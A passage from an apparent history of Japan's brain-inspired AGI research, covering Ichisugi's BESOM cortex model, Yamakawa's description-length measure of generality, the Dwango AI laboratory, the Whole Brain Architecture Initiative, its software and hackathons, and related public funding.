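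Ichisugi explained how the modules might fit together by comparing the brain to a computer, a comparison he called very rough. The basal ganglia, which can make any kind of decision, are like the processor, and the hippocampus is like the memory. In the areas of the cortex that learn from reward, the connections between neurons are the program, and the neurons firing at a given moment mark the point the program has reached. The emotions set the purpose of the whole system. The open problem was how such a system could efficiently acquire its programs and data structures, and he saw deep learning as one useful method.

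Yamakawa had a practical reason for keeping the parts separate. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that general intelligence depends on many connected features that a system has learned, and that nobody can take those apart by hand. A system modelled on the brain would still have parts that people could separate and use.

### Why they did not want to copy neurons

The British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system such as the brain: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical circuit that carries out the algorithm. In the basal ganglia, the computation is choosing the actions that bring the most reward, the algorithm is the actor and the critic, and the circuit is the striatum with its synapses and dopamine. Researchers attempting whole brain emulation copy the circuit and expect the algorithm and the computation to come with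 it. Whole brain architecture (WBA) researchers work mainly on the algorithm and take little more from the circuit than a diagram of which parts send signals to which.

Yamakawa thought that building AI on the model of the brain would be faster than emulating a brain. For emulation, scientists would need to record the whole brain's activity in fine detail, which they still could not do in 2021. They would then need to connect those complex processes to how the brain functions. Supporters of emulation would reject this second requirement, but the need for detailed recordings is harder for them to dismiss. Yamakawa also pointed out that modelling processes inside each neuron, such as metabolism, takes far more computing power.

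He argued for looking at the brain because people who combine learning algorithms face an enormous number of possible designs, and the brain is the one general intelligence they can examine. In his article for JSAI's joint feature of October 2016, he added arguments about project management. Engineers normally divide a machine according to its purpose, but an AGI has too many purposes for that, and the brain supplies a ready-made division. If every team matches its module to the brain from the start, the modules are more likely to fit together later. A shared preference for the more brain-like design also keeps the parts of a large project from diverging, and the team can check its design against the brain to find functions it has forgotten. These advantages would hold even if the brain's design were far from the best one.

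In December 2013, Yamakawa set out three scenarios for the remaining work. In the first, existing algorithms are enough and researchers only have to integrate them. In the second, a few algorithms are missing. In the third, researchers have to both find the missing algorithms and solve the integration. The difference affects any forecast, because a team can schedule integration work but not the discovery of an algorithm. Ichisugi's statement that the organ models were all available is closest to the first scenario, while his question marks over planning and language fit the third better.

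### Starting from a problem

The study group also pursued Yamakawa's "theory-guided neurocomputing", which works in the opposite direction. Researchers start at Marr's first level, with a computation that AI lacks, and then look to the brain for a hint.

Ichisugi's main example linked the hippocampus to the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out relevant facts. Suppose a household robot has to make tea. If it had the kind of associative memory that Ichisugi attributed to the hippocampus, it would see a kettle and recall things it had encountered with kettles before, such as water, cups and hot surfaces, without searching through the rest of its memory. This gives engineers something definite to try to build, though it would not solve the whole problem, because the fact that matters today may never have occurred together with a kettle.

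The method depends on someone having found a suitable circuit. In 2016 Yamakawa said the central problem for AGI was that a system has less data for each task as it takes on a wider range of them, and often has no time to collect more. It then has to deduce, by combining what it already knows. Traditional programs deduce with symbols, while deep learning stores knowledge as patterns spread over many numbers, known as distributed representations. So researchers could either link those patterns to symbols or find a way to deduce with the patterns directly. Brain science could help with the first option, because the language areas of the cortex had long been studied. Yamakawa had not yet seen any work relating the second option to the brain. He noted that most animals can barely deduce, and guessed that people rely on symbols at least to some extent.

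### BESOM, a model of the cortex

Ichisugi worked on the cortex, the organ he thought most important for intelligence. He based his model, BESOM, on the hypothesis that the cortex is a Bayesian network.

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, usually from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. Once some values are known, a program can work out the likely values of the rest, reasoning from causes to effects or from effects to causes. For example, a dark patch in a photograph could be a shadow or a stain. If a lamp turns out to have been behind an object in the scene, a shadow becomes more likely and a stain less likely, even though nobody has examined the patch further. Ichisugi counted this ability to weigh rival causes among the advantages of his approach, along with the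 ability to learn from incomplete data. Most deep learning relied on networks in which signals run only from input to output.

In BESOM, a variable corresponds to a macrocolumn, a column of cortex about half a millimetre across. The hundred or so thinner columns inside it correspond to the variable's possible values. According to an introductory note on Bayesian networks from AIST, Ichisugi's institute, the human cortex has about 200,000 variables. The network recognises something by finding the most probable combination of values for all its variables, given the sensory input. It learns by adjusting the probability tables, which the synapses store, and the pattern of arrows between variables.

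In a technical report of March 2008, Ichisugi called BESOM almost certainly the correct model, because the circuit he had derived mathematically agreed so well with the main features of cortical anatomy. He probably knew the anatomy when he designed the model, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Ichisugi (2011) described the algorithm as unfinished in *大脳皮質のアルゴリズム BESOM Ver.2.0* ("BESOM Ver. 2.0, an Algorithm of the Cerebral Cortex"). In May 2015 he still planned to look for evidence by reproducing known phenomena, such as the way neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges.

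The main practical difficulty was the amount of calculation. Exact inference in a Bayesian network generally takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Ichisugi's figures, his program of 2007 tried every combination, so the work for *n* variables grew as 2ⁿ. By 2009 he had reduced this to *n*⁴, and by 2012 to roughly *n*. Ichisugi and Takahashi (2014), in *The OOBP Recognition Algorithm for the BESOM Bayesian Network*, gained speed by restricting the probability tables. In the network that Ichisugi showed the study group in January 2014, the probability of an effect X is the average of what each of its *m* causes would predict alone:

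P(X | U₁, …, Uₘ) = (1/m) × [P(X | U₁) + … + P(X | Uₘ)]

With five causes that can each take twenty values, a full table must cover 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, while the average needs only 5 × 20 = 100 entries for each value of X. However, an average cannot represent two causes that produce an effect only when both are present. Making the tables more expressive remained one of Ichisugi's aims for years, and a public research grant supported work on it from 2018 to 2022.

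The programs were also tiny compared with the brain. They had one hidden variable in 2007 and between ten and a hundred by 2013. A four-layer version recognised about 92 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. Ichisugi compared this with 88 per cent for a simple linear classifier and over 99 per cent for the best deep learning system. A smaller network with three hidden variables learned, without labels, to register the slant of a vertical stroke and the shape and size of a circle. A model of the cortex should be able to do this, but it was far from planning or language.

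### The "big-switch" AI

Even if a team assembled its modules into a system that passed a list of tests, the system might still not be general. In March 2016, Yamakawa, Sakai and Arakawa wrote about the "big switch", a program that passes many tests by switching between narrow programs. Yamakawa returned to it later that year in *Proposing minimum knowledge description length principle for general-purpose AI*.

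In theory, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter already had a measure that such a program could not easily beat. It adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could generate:

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simpler environments count for more. But nobody can test a robot in so many environments. On a short list of known tasks, the big switch tends to score best. Developers who pursue the score then neglect AGI's purpose of handling tasks that nobody planned for.

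Yamakawa proposed measuring description length as well as performance. He defined the description length of a piece of knowledge as the length of the shortest way to write it. For example, a string of a hundred alternating 0s and 1s takes a hundred characters to write out, but a very short program can generate it. He hypothesized that, among systems that perform equally well on a finite set of tasks, the one with the shortest description is the most general.

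A general system can share knowledge between tasks. Yamakawa pictured knowledge as a hierarchy, from facts about one task, through facts about a family of tasks, to facts that apply to everything. Each piece of knowledge has a content, and each piece except the most general also has a condition for when to use it. For simplicity, he counted each content and each condition as one unit.

In an example with invented numbers, a system must handle twelve tasks: four card games, four kinds of medical image and four delivery routes. A general system needs one piece of knowledge for each task, one for each of the three families and one that applies to every task. That makes sixteen contents and fifteen conditions, or 31 units. A big-switch system has twelve separate programs, each with its own copy of the knowledge at all three levels and one condition that lets the switch select it. That makes 36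 contents and twelve conditions, or 48 units. If the thirteenth task is an unfamiliar card game, the general system can use what it has learned about card games. The big-switch system has four copies of that knowledge, but they are mixed into the programs for other games, so it cannot use them for the new one.

Yamakawa's example has five tasks and nine pieces of knowledge. The general system is 17 units long and the big switch is 20. (He gives the difference as four, but his totals differ by three.) The general system is shorter only because the big switch copies the most general piece five times. The three middle-level pieces make the general system slightly longer, because each needs a condition as well as its content. By this count, a shared piece shortens the system only when more than two tasks use it, so a contest that rewarded short programs would need tasks with much in common. Yamakawa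 did recommend tasks that draw on many levels of knowledge, and he suggested adding program length to the scoring of existing contests for household robots and game-playing programs.

He compared the idea to refactoring, in which programmers reorganize a program's code without changing what the program does. They often replace code that is repeated in several places with a single routine. Nobody had automated this, and he thought automating it would contribute to AGI.

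The evidence for the principle is thin. Yamakawa concluded that his example supported it, but the result follows from the set-up, because he had designed the general system to use sharing and its rival to use copying. He assumed that knowledge divides into separate pieces, which he admitted is not obvious. He also ignored the space that a narrow program can save by merging its levels. He had run a small test with Sakai and Arakawa on programs that sort lists, and those that switched between several sub-programs were long for their speed. But sorting programs do not learn, and he acknowledged that the principle still needed testing in systems that do.

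### How well anyone needs to understand the brain

The obvious objection to the whole plan is that the brain is too poorly understood to build from. Ichisugi and Yamakawa had different replies.

Ichisugi denied in 2014, as he had in his 2013 talk, that the brain was much of a mystery. He wrote that many people explain its superiority over computers by some undiscovered principle of information processing, and he called this a modern form of vitalism, the old belief that living things contain a special force. He argued that the successful models in computational neuroscience had all been quite ordinary and easy to reproduce on a computer. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who model the brain on computers will mostly succeed with the parts that suit computers, and their successful models cannot include a principle that nobody has discovered.

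His own explanation was that evolution had built knowledge into the brain. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm does better than the others when averaged over all possible problems, so a good algorithm needs assumptions that suit the problems it will actually face. Some of these are very general, such as that things usually change smoothly, while others belong to particular areas of the cortex. Ichisugi (2013), in *Similarities and differences between the cerebral cortex and Deep Learning*, argued that the brain has important features that deep learning lacked, and in January 2014 he gave examples. One visual area records where an object is relative to the retina, another relative to the body, and a third relative to the surroundings. An engineer could build that arrangement into a network. However, he warned that merely imitating the brain would probably not perform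 well.

Yamakawa accepted more of the objection. In 2016, as in the 2014 survey, he wanted to use the brain as a reference rather than copy it outright. Neuroscientists had long studied either the behaviour of the whole brain or the activity of a few neurons, with little in between. He thought this gap was closing because new methods let neuroscientists record and control about a thousand neurons at once in animals.

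The brain ruled out fewer designs than the founders had hoped, which made it less useful as a reference. By 2021 Yamakawa considered regions as large as the hippocampus or the basal ganglia too coarse a guide for reproducing what the brain does. He wanted to work instead at the level of groups of nearly identical neurons, which he called uniform circuits. Neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few regions, so his team filled the gaps with hypotheses about function that fit the known anatomy. One circuit can have several such hypotheses. This approach makes the plan more workable for programmers, who can follow a diagram without being neuroscientists. It also shows that the critics were largely right about the original plan, which had one algorithm for each brain region.

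### The roadmaps and large language models

Ichisugi's draft roadmap of January 2014 ran from 2013 to "2020?". It started with a model of the cortex, added the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and other parts of the brain, and ended with human-like intelligence. He listed the applications in order as pattern recognition, robot control, simple labour, support for many kinds of work, and finally advanced language processing. He offered the roadmap as a basis for discussion. In May 2015 he hoped for results that would lead to practical use in five to ten years, and put major effects on society 20 to 30 years away, again with a question mark.

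The roadmap was wrong about how AI would develop as well as about the date. Advanced language processing, which he had put last, came from large language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers built them without modeling the hippocampus or the cerebellum. In a 2026 survey of AI models, the Japan Science and Technology Agency describes perception, understanding and action as fields that developed separately until about the 2010s. It now counts large language models and foundation models, which people adapt to many tasks, among the core technologies for all three.

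Yamakawa's 2016 analysis has held up better than the roadmap. He identified deduction with distributed representations as one of two ways forward, and large language models use such representations for whatever reasoning they do, although this advance did not come from modeling the brain.

Large language models are also awkward for his description-length principle, because they handle many tasks but are very large. The size of a network is only an upper limit on its description length, and someone might be able to express the same knowledge much more briefly, so these models do not refute him. But until someone can do that, nobody can use the principle to decide whether such a model is general or an enormous big switch.

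Ichisugi remained unconvinced by these systems. In their slides of 30 May 2025, *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* ("Designing a Brain-like AGI Architecture that Acquires Control Programs for Action, Inference and Dialogue through Reinforcement Learning"), Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues objected that a language model can keep its internal state only as text, which is vague and hard to search. They thought longer reasoning would not help, since it would only accumulate inaccurate inferences. They also cited a 2025 report by the American AI society AAAI, in which 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That opinion survey predates the models of 2026, and a researcher can doubt scaling without believing in a brain-like alternative.

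Their own design descends from the computer analogy of 2014. A set of learned rules, which they place in the prefrontal cortex, controls the flow of information between registers and an associative memory. At each step the system infers a new proposition and adds it to the memory. They noted that this resembles a language model, which infers the next piece of text and adds it to the conversation. They expected the stricter limits on reading and writing memory to make learning easier. One of their test tasks is to fetch a key from one room, take it to a box in another and get the gold inside.

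They had checked that the components work at a basic level, but had not yet built the whole system. Scaling up BESOM was still on their list of unsolved problems eighteen years after the first program. Yamakawa's branch had a similar difficulty. In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) wrote that the WBA approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems", and proposed a framework for building and testing them. The framework compares the software with the brain in several ways, including whether damage to a component produces the same faults as damage to the corresponding part of a brain.

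Nobody has tried the approach on a large scale, so none of this proves that it could not work. The grant for BESOM was 4.55 million yen over four years. Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2022) opened a crowdfunding page for WBA research, which had no supporters in March 2025. Still, a small group continues to work on the approach. Taniguchi (2025), in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, applied it to robotics with a probabilistic model of the whole brain.

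At a 2023 meeting, *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会* ("The 37th Whole Brain Architecture Study Group"), Ichisugi said that over the previous ten years neural networks had spread through society and people had almost stopped claiming that AGI was impossible. In his 2025 slides, he announced that he would retire at the end of the fiscal year and suggested that brain-like AGI might be achievable if more researchers helped fill in the details of his outline design.

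## The Dwango laboratory, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and the hackathons, 2014 to 2017

The plan to build general AI from brain-like modules required funding and more programmers than the study group's founders could supply. Within two years of the first meeting, the founders had a company laboratory, a non-profit organization and a growing number of volunteers.

### A laboratory at a video company

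Nobuo Kawakami, the founder and chairman of Dwango, which runs the Japanese video site Niconico, came to the study group's third meeting in 2014 and took an interest in whole brain architecture. Yamakawa said in an August 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, that Kawakami's interest led Dwango to open an AI laboratory, and that he himself left Fujitsu Laboratories after 22 years to direct it. Accounts date the opening to October or November 2014, possibly because the laboratory started in one month and was announced in the next.

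Yamakawa argued for generality on economic grounds. Engineers used to build a separate system for each job, such as recognising faces, and a firm that became very good at one job could stay ahead of its rivals. Deep learning could recognise all sorts of objects with the same method, so skill in a single area gave a firm less protection. He expected the same change in robotics. Japanese firms were good at programming robots by hand, but he thought that once robots could learn their control programs from data, these firms would fall behind so fast that they could never catch up with their competitors.

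In slides for a Kobe University lecture in January 2017, Yamakawa compared AGI to the general-purpose computer. Companies once sold machines that only did word processing. When ordinary computers became good enough at it for most customers, extra quality mattered little and people chose mainly on price. A general product is easier to make cheaply because it serves many markets, so the dedicated machines disappeared. He expected AGI to compete with narrow AI in the same way.

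Yamakawa also gave the example of a stranded Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Designers can efficiently program its usual work by hand, but they cannot foresee every way it might get stuck. He wanted to leave routine tasks to specialised programs and use general intelligence for the exceptions.

These reasons for investing in AGI don't explain why Dwango in particular did. In the 2015 interview, Yamakawa said that better AI directly raised Google's advertising income, which then paid for more AI research, and that Japan had few IT companies with a similar business. He cited an estimate that Google's research budget exceeded one trillion yen. He said Dwango's laboratory existed to help provide the next generation with AI that would be useful against problems such as climate change and food shortages. This sounds more like patronage than product development, and a laboratory that depends on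 a patron can lose its funding when the patron's situation changes.

In 2015 Naoya Arakawa, who worked at the laboratory, described its function as promotional, a hub where AGI researchers could stay in touch. He was not a neutral observer, but he had no obvious reason to play down the laboratory's research.

The laboratory later published research, much of it about connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a brain. *Whole brain architecture development based on connectomes*, by Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues, proposed a platform that would take its wiring from data on the circuits of the entire brain. A programmer using such a map can see that two areas are connected, but also has to know the role of the connection. Bottom-up connections carry information from the senses towards areas that handle more abstract features, and top-down connections run the other way. *Top-down and bottom-up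 classification between areas in mouse cerebral cortex*, by Hayami, Negishi and colleagues (2018), aimed to sort the connections in the mouse cortex into these two kinds so that others could join machine-learning modules accordingly.

The two papers together list seven people at the laboratory. It may have employed others, but this was a small group compared with the foreign laboratories on Yamakawa's map of AGI developers in the 2017 lecture. Beside the entry for DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, he quoted its head, Demis Hassabis, as saying in July 2016 that the goal for the year was "to build a rat level AI".

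### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

The study group's organisers founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) in August 2015. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) describes WBAI's purpose as supporting research towards AI with human-like cognitive abilities through studying the brain's entire architecture. Yamakawa chaired the initiative. His deputies were Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who had helped start the study group, and Koichi Takahashi of the RIKEN research institute. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya was an adviser.

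The business newspaper *Nikkei* reported WBAI as a project of Dwango and the University of Tokyo. WBAI objected in a post that Hatena, a Japanese bookmarking site, reproduces in part. It conceded that its officers had their main jobs at Dwango, the university and national institutes such as RIKEN, but said that an independent board and a steering committee decided its policy and that it kept separate accounts. *Nikkei* had also written that WBAI would open its AI to participants in the research. WBAI answered that it meant to publish all of its technology for everyone.

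The two organisations were funded separately but shared many of the same people. Yamakawa ran both, and the connectome paper lists both as affiliations for each of its four authors. When the Future of Life Institute asked him in 2017 how WBAI differed from the commercial work, he replied that it promoted research and development on whole brain architecture as a whole. In practice, Dwango paid a few researchers, while WBAI organised events and looked for volunteers to work on the project.

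In his lecture, Yamakawa explained what each group would do. Professors and researchers at national institutes would act as WBAI's "eyes and ears", finding technical problems, breaking them into smaller ones and pointing out a direction. Students would work on important individual problems under their guidance and build careers. Engineers would enjoy writing code, improve their skills and share the results. Companies and investors would contribute business ideas and find people to hire. Donations and sponsorship would cover the costs, and some companies helped in kind. Panasonic, for example, lent the study group a hall in Tokyo for its fourteenth meeting, in May 2016.

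WBAI wanted 10,000 engineers. By October 2016, the study group had met sixteen times with about 200 people at each meeting, and its Facebook group had more than 3,600 members. These numbers were large for a subject that had only recently become respectable, but they do not show how many of these people wrote code. For people who wanted to write code, WBAI ran an online chat group and held meetings every second Wednesday, with a video link for those outside Tokyo.

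Yamakawa relied on the brain as a shared reference to keep the volunteers' modules compatible. He thought that with enough contributors, everyone might suddenly notice one day that AGI was finished. This seems optimistic, because large open-source projects generally need a few people who understand the whole system and can reject contributions that don't fit. Yamakawa himself had identified integration as a possible bottleneck in 2013.

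WBAI's mission was to make human-friendly AGI "a public good for all of mankind". In 2015, members of the project also wanted AGI to be completed in Japan before anywhere else. The two aims were compatible, since a Japanese group could finish first and then give the result away. But openness was a disadvantage in a race, because foreign companies with far more computers could use anything WBAI published. In his slides, Yamakawa invited companies to use the results to make themselves more competitive.

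### How much public money was for AGI

In May 2015, the national institute AIST opened its Artificial Intelligence Research Center under Jun'ichi Tsujii. In July, NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial technology, announced a plan for a centre of excellence in AI. It also paid for at least one of the AIST centre's projects on intelligent robots. In September, the Japan Science and Technology Agency accepted a project on symbol emergence in robotics into its CREST funding programme.

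Researchers in symbol emergence want robots to form categories and learn words from their own experience. A robot that has handled many cups, heard the sound they make and listened to people talk about them might learn what the word "cup" refers to without a programmer defining it. This approach tries to solve the symbol grounding problem directly, and the community around it aimed at human-level AI in robots. But the title of the CREST project ended in "robotics for home service applications". The state was funding household robots, and the researchers could pursue their more general ambition as long as it helped develop them.

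AIST also employed people who wanted to build AGI. Ichisugi worked there, and Yamakawa became a visiting researcher at the new centre in 2015. Ichisugi's slides from May 2015, hosted by AIST, present models of the visual, language, motor and prefrontal areas as steps towards a model of the whole brain. His practical aim for the visual model was a deep understanding of images that shadows, glass, mirrors or snow would not disrupt. This would be useful in robotics whether or not it led to general intelligence.

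The University of Electro-Communications, a smaller institution in western Tokyo, made the clearest public commitment to AGI. On 1 July 2016, it opened what it called the first AI research centre at a national university. The university said the centre's goal was general-purpose AI that could live alongside people, which would also be the common basis for its work on science, design and services. The centre's affiliated faculty included Yamakawa, a visiting professor at the university since 2015, and Satoshi Kurihara, who had already spoken at a WBAI event.

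WBAI's circle also obtained public computing power. RIKEN and others were developing a successor to K, Japan's leading supercomputer, and the planners had added a category for applications on how neural circuits produce thought and what AI could learn from them. Doya led a project that won a place in this category. It combined analysis of large brain datasets, simulation at the scale of a whole brain, and development of brain-like AI. WBAI welcomed the project because training a brain-like system would need a lot of computation. The project included neuron-level simulation, which the WBA method is meant to avoid, but the two efforts could share data.

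According to MEXT (2024), the education and science ministry, the aims of RIKEN's AI centre included using AI to extend Japan's existing strengths and studying the ethics and law of living with AI. The communications institute NICT opened a centre in April 2017 to share its accumulated data with companies, universities and government. Very little of this public money was explicitly for AGI, and researchers who cared about AGI mostly worked on it inside projects that the state had funded for other reasons.

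### BriCA, software for joining modules

Volunteers needed shared software to combine their modules. At SIG-AGI's first meeting, in December 2015, Itaya, Takahashi and colleagues presented a paper on one such platform. *Brain-inspired Computing Architecture (BriCA)* described software that could connect and run any number of machine-learning components. Arakawa and Yamakawa were among the paper's seven authors.

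In 2017 Yamakawa showed a scheme for combining modules that different volunteers might write, such as one for the visual cortex and one for the basal ganglia, which choose actions. Someone first writes a description of the architecture that lists the modules and specifies which ones send data to which. This description doesn't depend on any particular computer. The execution platform then runs the modules, lets them learn and manages the computing resources they need. A separate tool called BiCAmon displays the architecture as a brain. If the visual module turns out to be poor, the team can replace it and keep the rest.

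Researchers could take the connections in the description from a connectome, an approach the Dwango laboratory's papers dealt with. If the connectome records a strong connection from one area to another, the programmer joins the corresponding modules in the same direction. Yamakawa called the resulting reference model a whole-brain connectomic architecture. Nobody had a complete connectome of the human brain, so the laboratory's staff worked with data from mice.

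Takahashi soon had to explain how BriCA differed from TensorFlow, the machine-learning software that Google had just released. After reading Google's paper and the source code, he wrote that TensorFlow was extremely well made. A TensorFlow program is a network of mathematical operations on arrays of numbers, and he considered it closer to data-analysis software. BriCA was closer to ROS, a system that roboticists use to let separately written programs, such as one for a camera and one for an arm, exchange data. A team could therefore use TensorFlow to build a module and BriCA to connect it to other modules.

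The distinction was reasonable, but it left BriCA a rather narrow role. Yamakawa's slides list BriCA alongside TensorFlow, ROS and Chainer (a deep learning framework from the Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks) as platforms on which an architecture might run. A volunteer who already knew one of the other three had little reason to learn BriCA unless several teams were going to combine their modules.

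### LIS, a world for the agent to learn in

Yamakawa divided intelligence into an adult kind and a child kind. The adult kind includes arithmetic, logic and planning. People understand how they do these things, so they can program machines to do them, as AI researchers had since the 1950s. The child kind includes recognising a face or knowing that a cup pushed off a table will fall. People can't explain how they do this, so machines have to learn it, and computers had only recently become fast enough. He thought deep learning had made the child kind achievable, and that the next task was to combine the two.

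Life in Silico (LIS) was a simulated world in which an AI agent could learn as infants do, by acting and seeing what happens. WBAI's developers built it on Unity, a free video game engine, and published the code online with recent deep learning methods included. The slides describe it as a simulator for the thousand days in which an AI grows to the age of three. Yamakawa called this the "democratisation of AGI", because anyone could design a world and try out an agent in it without owning a robot.

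His main example of learning to act from images was the deep Q-network, which DeepMind had trained on Atari games. In a simulated world, an agent of this type works in a loop. The game engine draws what the agent sees and passes the image to a deep network. The network calculates a value Q(s, a) for each action a that the agent could take in the situation s, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and sometimes a random one so that it keeps discovering things. The engine then moves the agent, draws the new view and reports any reward r. The program compares its earlier estimate with a target:

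target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the new situation, and the program takes the highest value among the actions a′ available there. As in the formula for the basal ganglia, γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent gets a reward for touching a red ball on the far side of a room. At first the network's estimated value is 0.5 for going forward, 0.2 for turning left and 0.1 for turning right, so the agent goes forward. It receives no reward yet, but the ball now looks bigger, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 0.9. If γ is also 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The program adjusts the network to raise its estimate for going forward in the first image from 0.5 towards 0.81. After many such steps, the agent learns to approach the ball from a distance without being programmed to recognise a ball.

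This agent uses a single network to turn images into actions, so it is not a whole brain architecture. A brain-like version would process the image in a cortex module, use the result to choose an action in a basal ganglia module, and add modules for other brain regions where they help. Its developers would then have to show that this division improved something, such as how quickly the agent learned a second task.

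LIS was in public use by April 2016. By January 2017, Yamakawa was listing DeepMind Lab, Facebook's TorchCraft and OpenAI's Universe as similar platforms that had recently appeared. Their release was consistent with his argument that simulated worlds were a good way to train general agents, but it also made LIS less necessary, since volunteers could now use a large laboratory's platform instead.

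### The hackathons

WBAI brought its volunteers and software together at hackathons, where teams write a program in a few days. It held the first in September 2015, a month after it was founded. Three students, Takeshi Itoh, Ayaka Kato and Jumpei Ukita, won with a model of how place cells develop in the hippocampus.

A place cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is in one particular spot. As a rat explores a new box, different cells come to respond to different parts of it, and their combined activity represents the rat's location. An artificial agent could use a similar module between seeing and acting. If two corners of a room look the same but only one has food, an agent that chooses its actions from the current image alone must value both corners equally. With a place-cell module, it could take into account how it got there, tell the corners apart and learn to turn towards the food.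 The winning entry modelled how place cells develop, which is only one stage between sensory input and action, but WBAI needed models like this, each covering one function of one part of the brain, that other people might connect to the rest.

The second hackathon took place at Keio University's Hiyoshi campus from 8 to 10 October 2016. This time the organisers gave each team a simple prototype of a brain-like cognitive architecture, already connected to a virtual environment on a game engine and able to act and learn in it, and asked the teams to make "something" out of it. The theme was autonomy, meaning that the agent perceives, decides and acts in a continuous cycle. JSAI, which turned thirty that year, linked the event to its anniversary programme. According to WBAI's announcement, the society did so because open technology would help people work out how humanity could coexist with fast-improving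 AI.

Without the supplied prototype, a team might have spent most of the three days getting a camera image into a program. The task was so open, though, that the entries must have been hard to compare. One team might build an agent that learns quickly and another an agent that resembles the brain more closely, and no single measure covers both. A weekend's judging also could not show whether an agent was general. A "big switch" program could have done well, since a demonstration in one virtual world is a much weaker test than the ones Yamakawa and his colleagues had criticised earlier that year.

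The series continued after 2017 at about one event a year. The fourth hackathon was held in Tokyo from 6 to 8 October 2018. *Hackathon:The Fourth WBA Hackathon* (Kosugi, 2018) describes an entry that used evolution strategies, a method in which a program makes many slightly different copies of a network, tries each one on the task, and shifts the network towards the copies that scored best. Kosugi's team chose it because it learned fast and because the other teams were unlikely to use it. They also guessed that it would suit a system whose modules do not all run in step. This is plausible, since the method needs only a final score and does not have to trace an error back through every module.

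The team, which won a prize for excellence, first simplified its model and added reinforcement learning, then split the program into modules to make it look more like a real brain. This order is sensible in a short competition, but it reverses the WBA method, which starts from the anatomy. Kosugi's reasons for the design were speed, novelty and a hypothesis about timing, and none of them came from neuroscience.

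### What the volunteers produced

Within weeks, WBAI presented its first results abroad. On 7 November 2015, it held an hour-long session in Lyon at BICA, a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures that it also sponsored. According to the programme in BICA 2015's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015), Yamakawa introduced the approach and Takahashi spoke about open development platforms. The three students then had ten minutes to present their work on place cells. The session ended with a panel called "Is WBA whole brain simulation?", so the organisers evidently expected even specialists to confuse their approach with emulation.

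A year later, the subject had special sessions at ICONIP 2016, an international conference on neural networks. Yamakawa and Takashi Omori of Tamagawa University chaired one of them, according to the programme from APNNS, the Asia-Pacific society behind the conference. Arakawa and Yamakawa presented their account of WBAI there. Earlier that afternoon, Ichisugi presented a way to improve learning in BESOM, his model of the cortex, and Omori presented a model of emotion as a system for calculating value. Both papers were about parts of a brain and came from researchers who had worked on such models for years, not from hackathon teams.

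The hackathons are better evidence that WBAI could train and recruit people than that its method worked. Three students went from a weekend competition to an international conference in two months, which few young researchers manage. The second event's prototype shows that the developers could connect a brain-like program to a simulated world and have it learn there. But no entry from these years became an architecture that others extended until it covered most of the brain, which was the goal of open development. Publicity was also part of the purpose, and a three-day contest with a game engine probably attracted programmers who would not have attended a neuroscience lecture.

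Dwango also funded training more directly. The University of Tokyo's *Research and Education* page lists a "Toyota / Dwango Advanced AI Scholarship" among the programmes it works with. Such a scholarship increases the number of AI specialists in Japan, whatever they go on to study.

### The end of the laboratory

In December 2017, Kawakami gave up Dwango's chairmanship and became a director and chief technology officer. Hodgkins (2017) reported that he wanted to concentrate on new technology and planned to strengthen Niconico and work on AI and education. The laboratory was still presenting research on the mouse cortex in June 2018.

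By then Dwango had another research department, Dwango Media Village, whose work was much closer to the company's business. In August 2018, Dwango announced that the department would show a system that used reinforcement learning to make imaginary creatures move in real time at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference (Dwango, 2018). A video site company could use this fairly easily, whereas a wiring diagram of the mouse cortex would have taken many years to turn into a product, if it ever did.

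The AI laboratory closed in 2019. The reason is unclear, though the lack of a product may well have contributed. Yamakawa joined Matsuo's group at the University of Tokyo that summer. *Activity Report for 2019* (Shimizu, 2019) quotes him on his new subject, world models, with which a system learns how its surroundings behave without being given a particular task. This was close to what he had wanted an agent to learn in LIS.

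Because WBAI had its own board and accounts, it could carry on without Dwango. It still depended on volunteers and had moved some of its activity online. Its first international workshop, in July 2024, drew more than 100 people, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *[Call for Data & Paper] 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). For the second, in February 2025, the organisers asked participants to submit data for brain reference architectures, the diagrams programmers are meant to build from.

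## Forecasts of the singularity and its effect on work, 2012 to 2016

Outside the small circle planning a brain-like AI, people in Japan mostly heard about the singularity as a date, 2045. The title of astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda's popular book *The 2045 Problem* became a common name for the subject. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) suggests that few people would have reacted to the number 2045 two years earlier. Newspaper coverage of AI grew at about the same time. Yamamoto (2019), in the introduction to *人工知能と経済* ("AI and the Economy"), counts 107 articles mentioning AI in the morning *Nikkei* in 2014 and 1,096 in 2016. Economists were slower to study the subject, partly because few organisations used AI yet and there was little data. The forecasts of these years therefore rest mostly on extrapolation, simple models and comparisons with the industrial revolution.

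### Matsuda's 2045 problem

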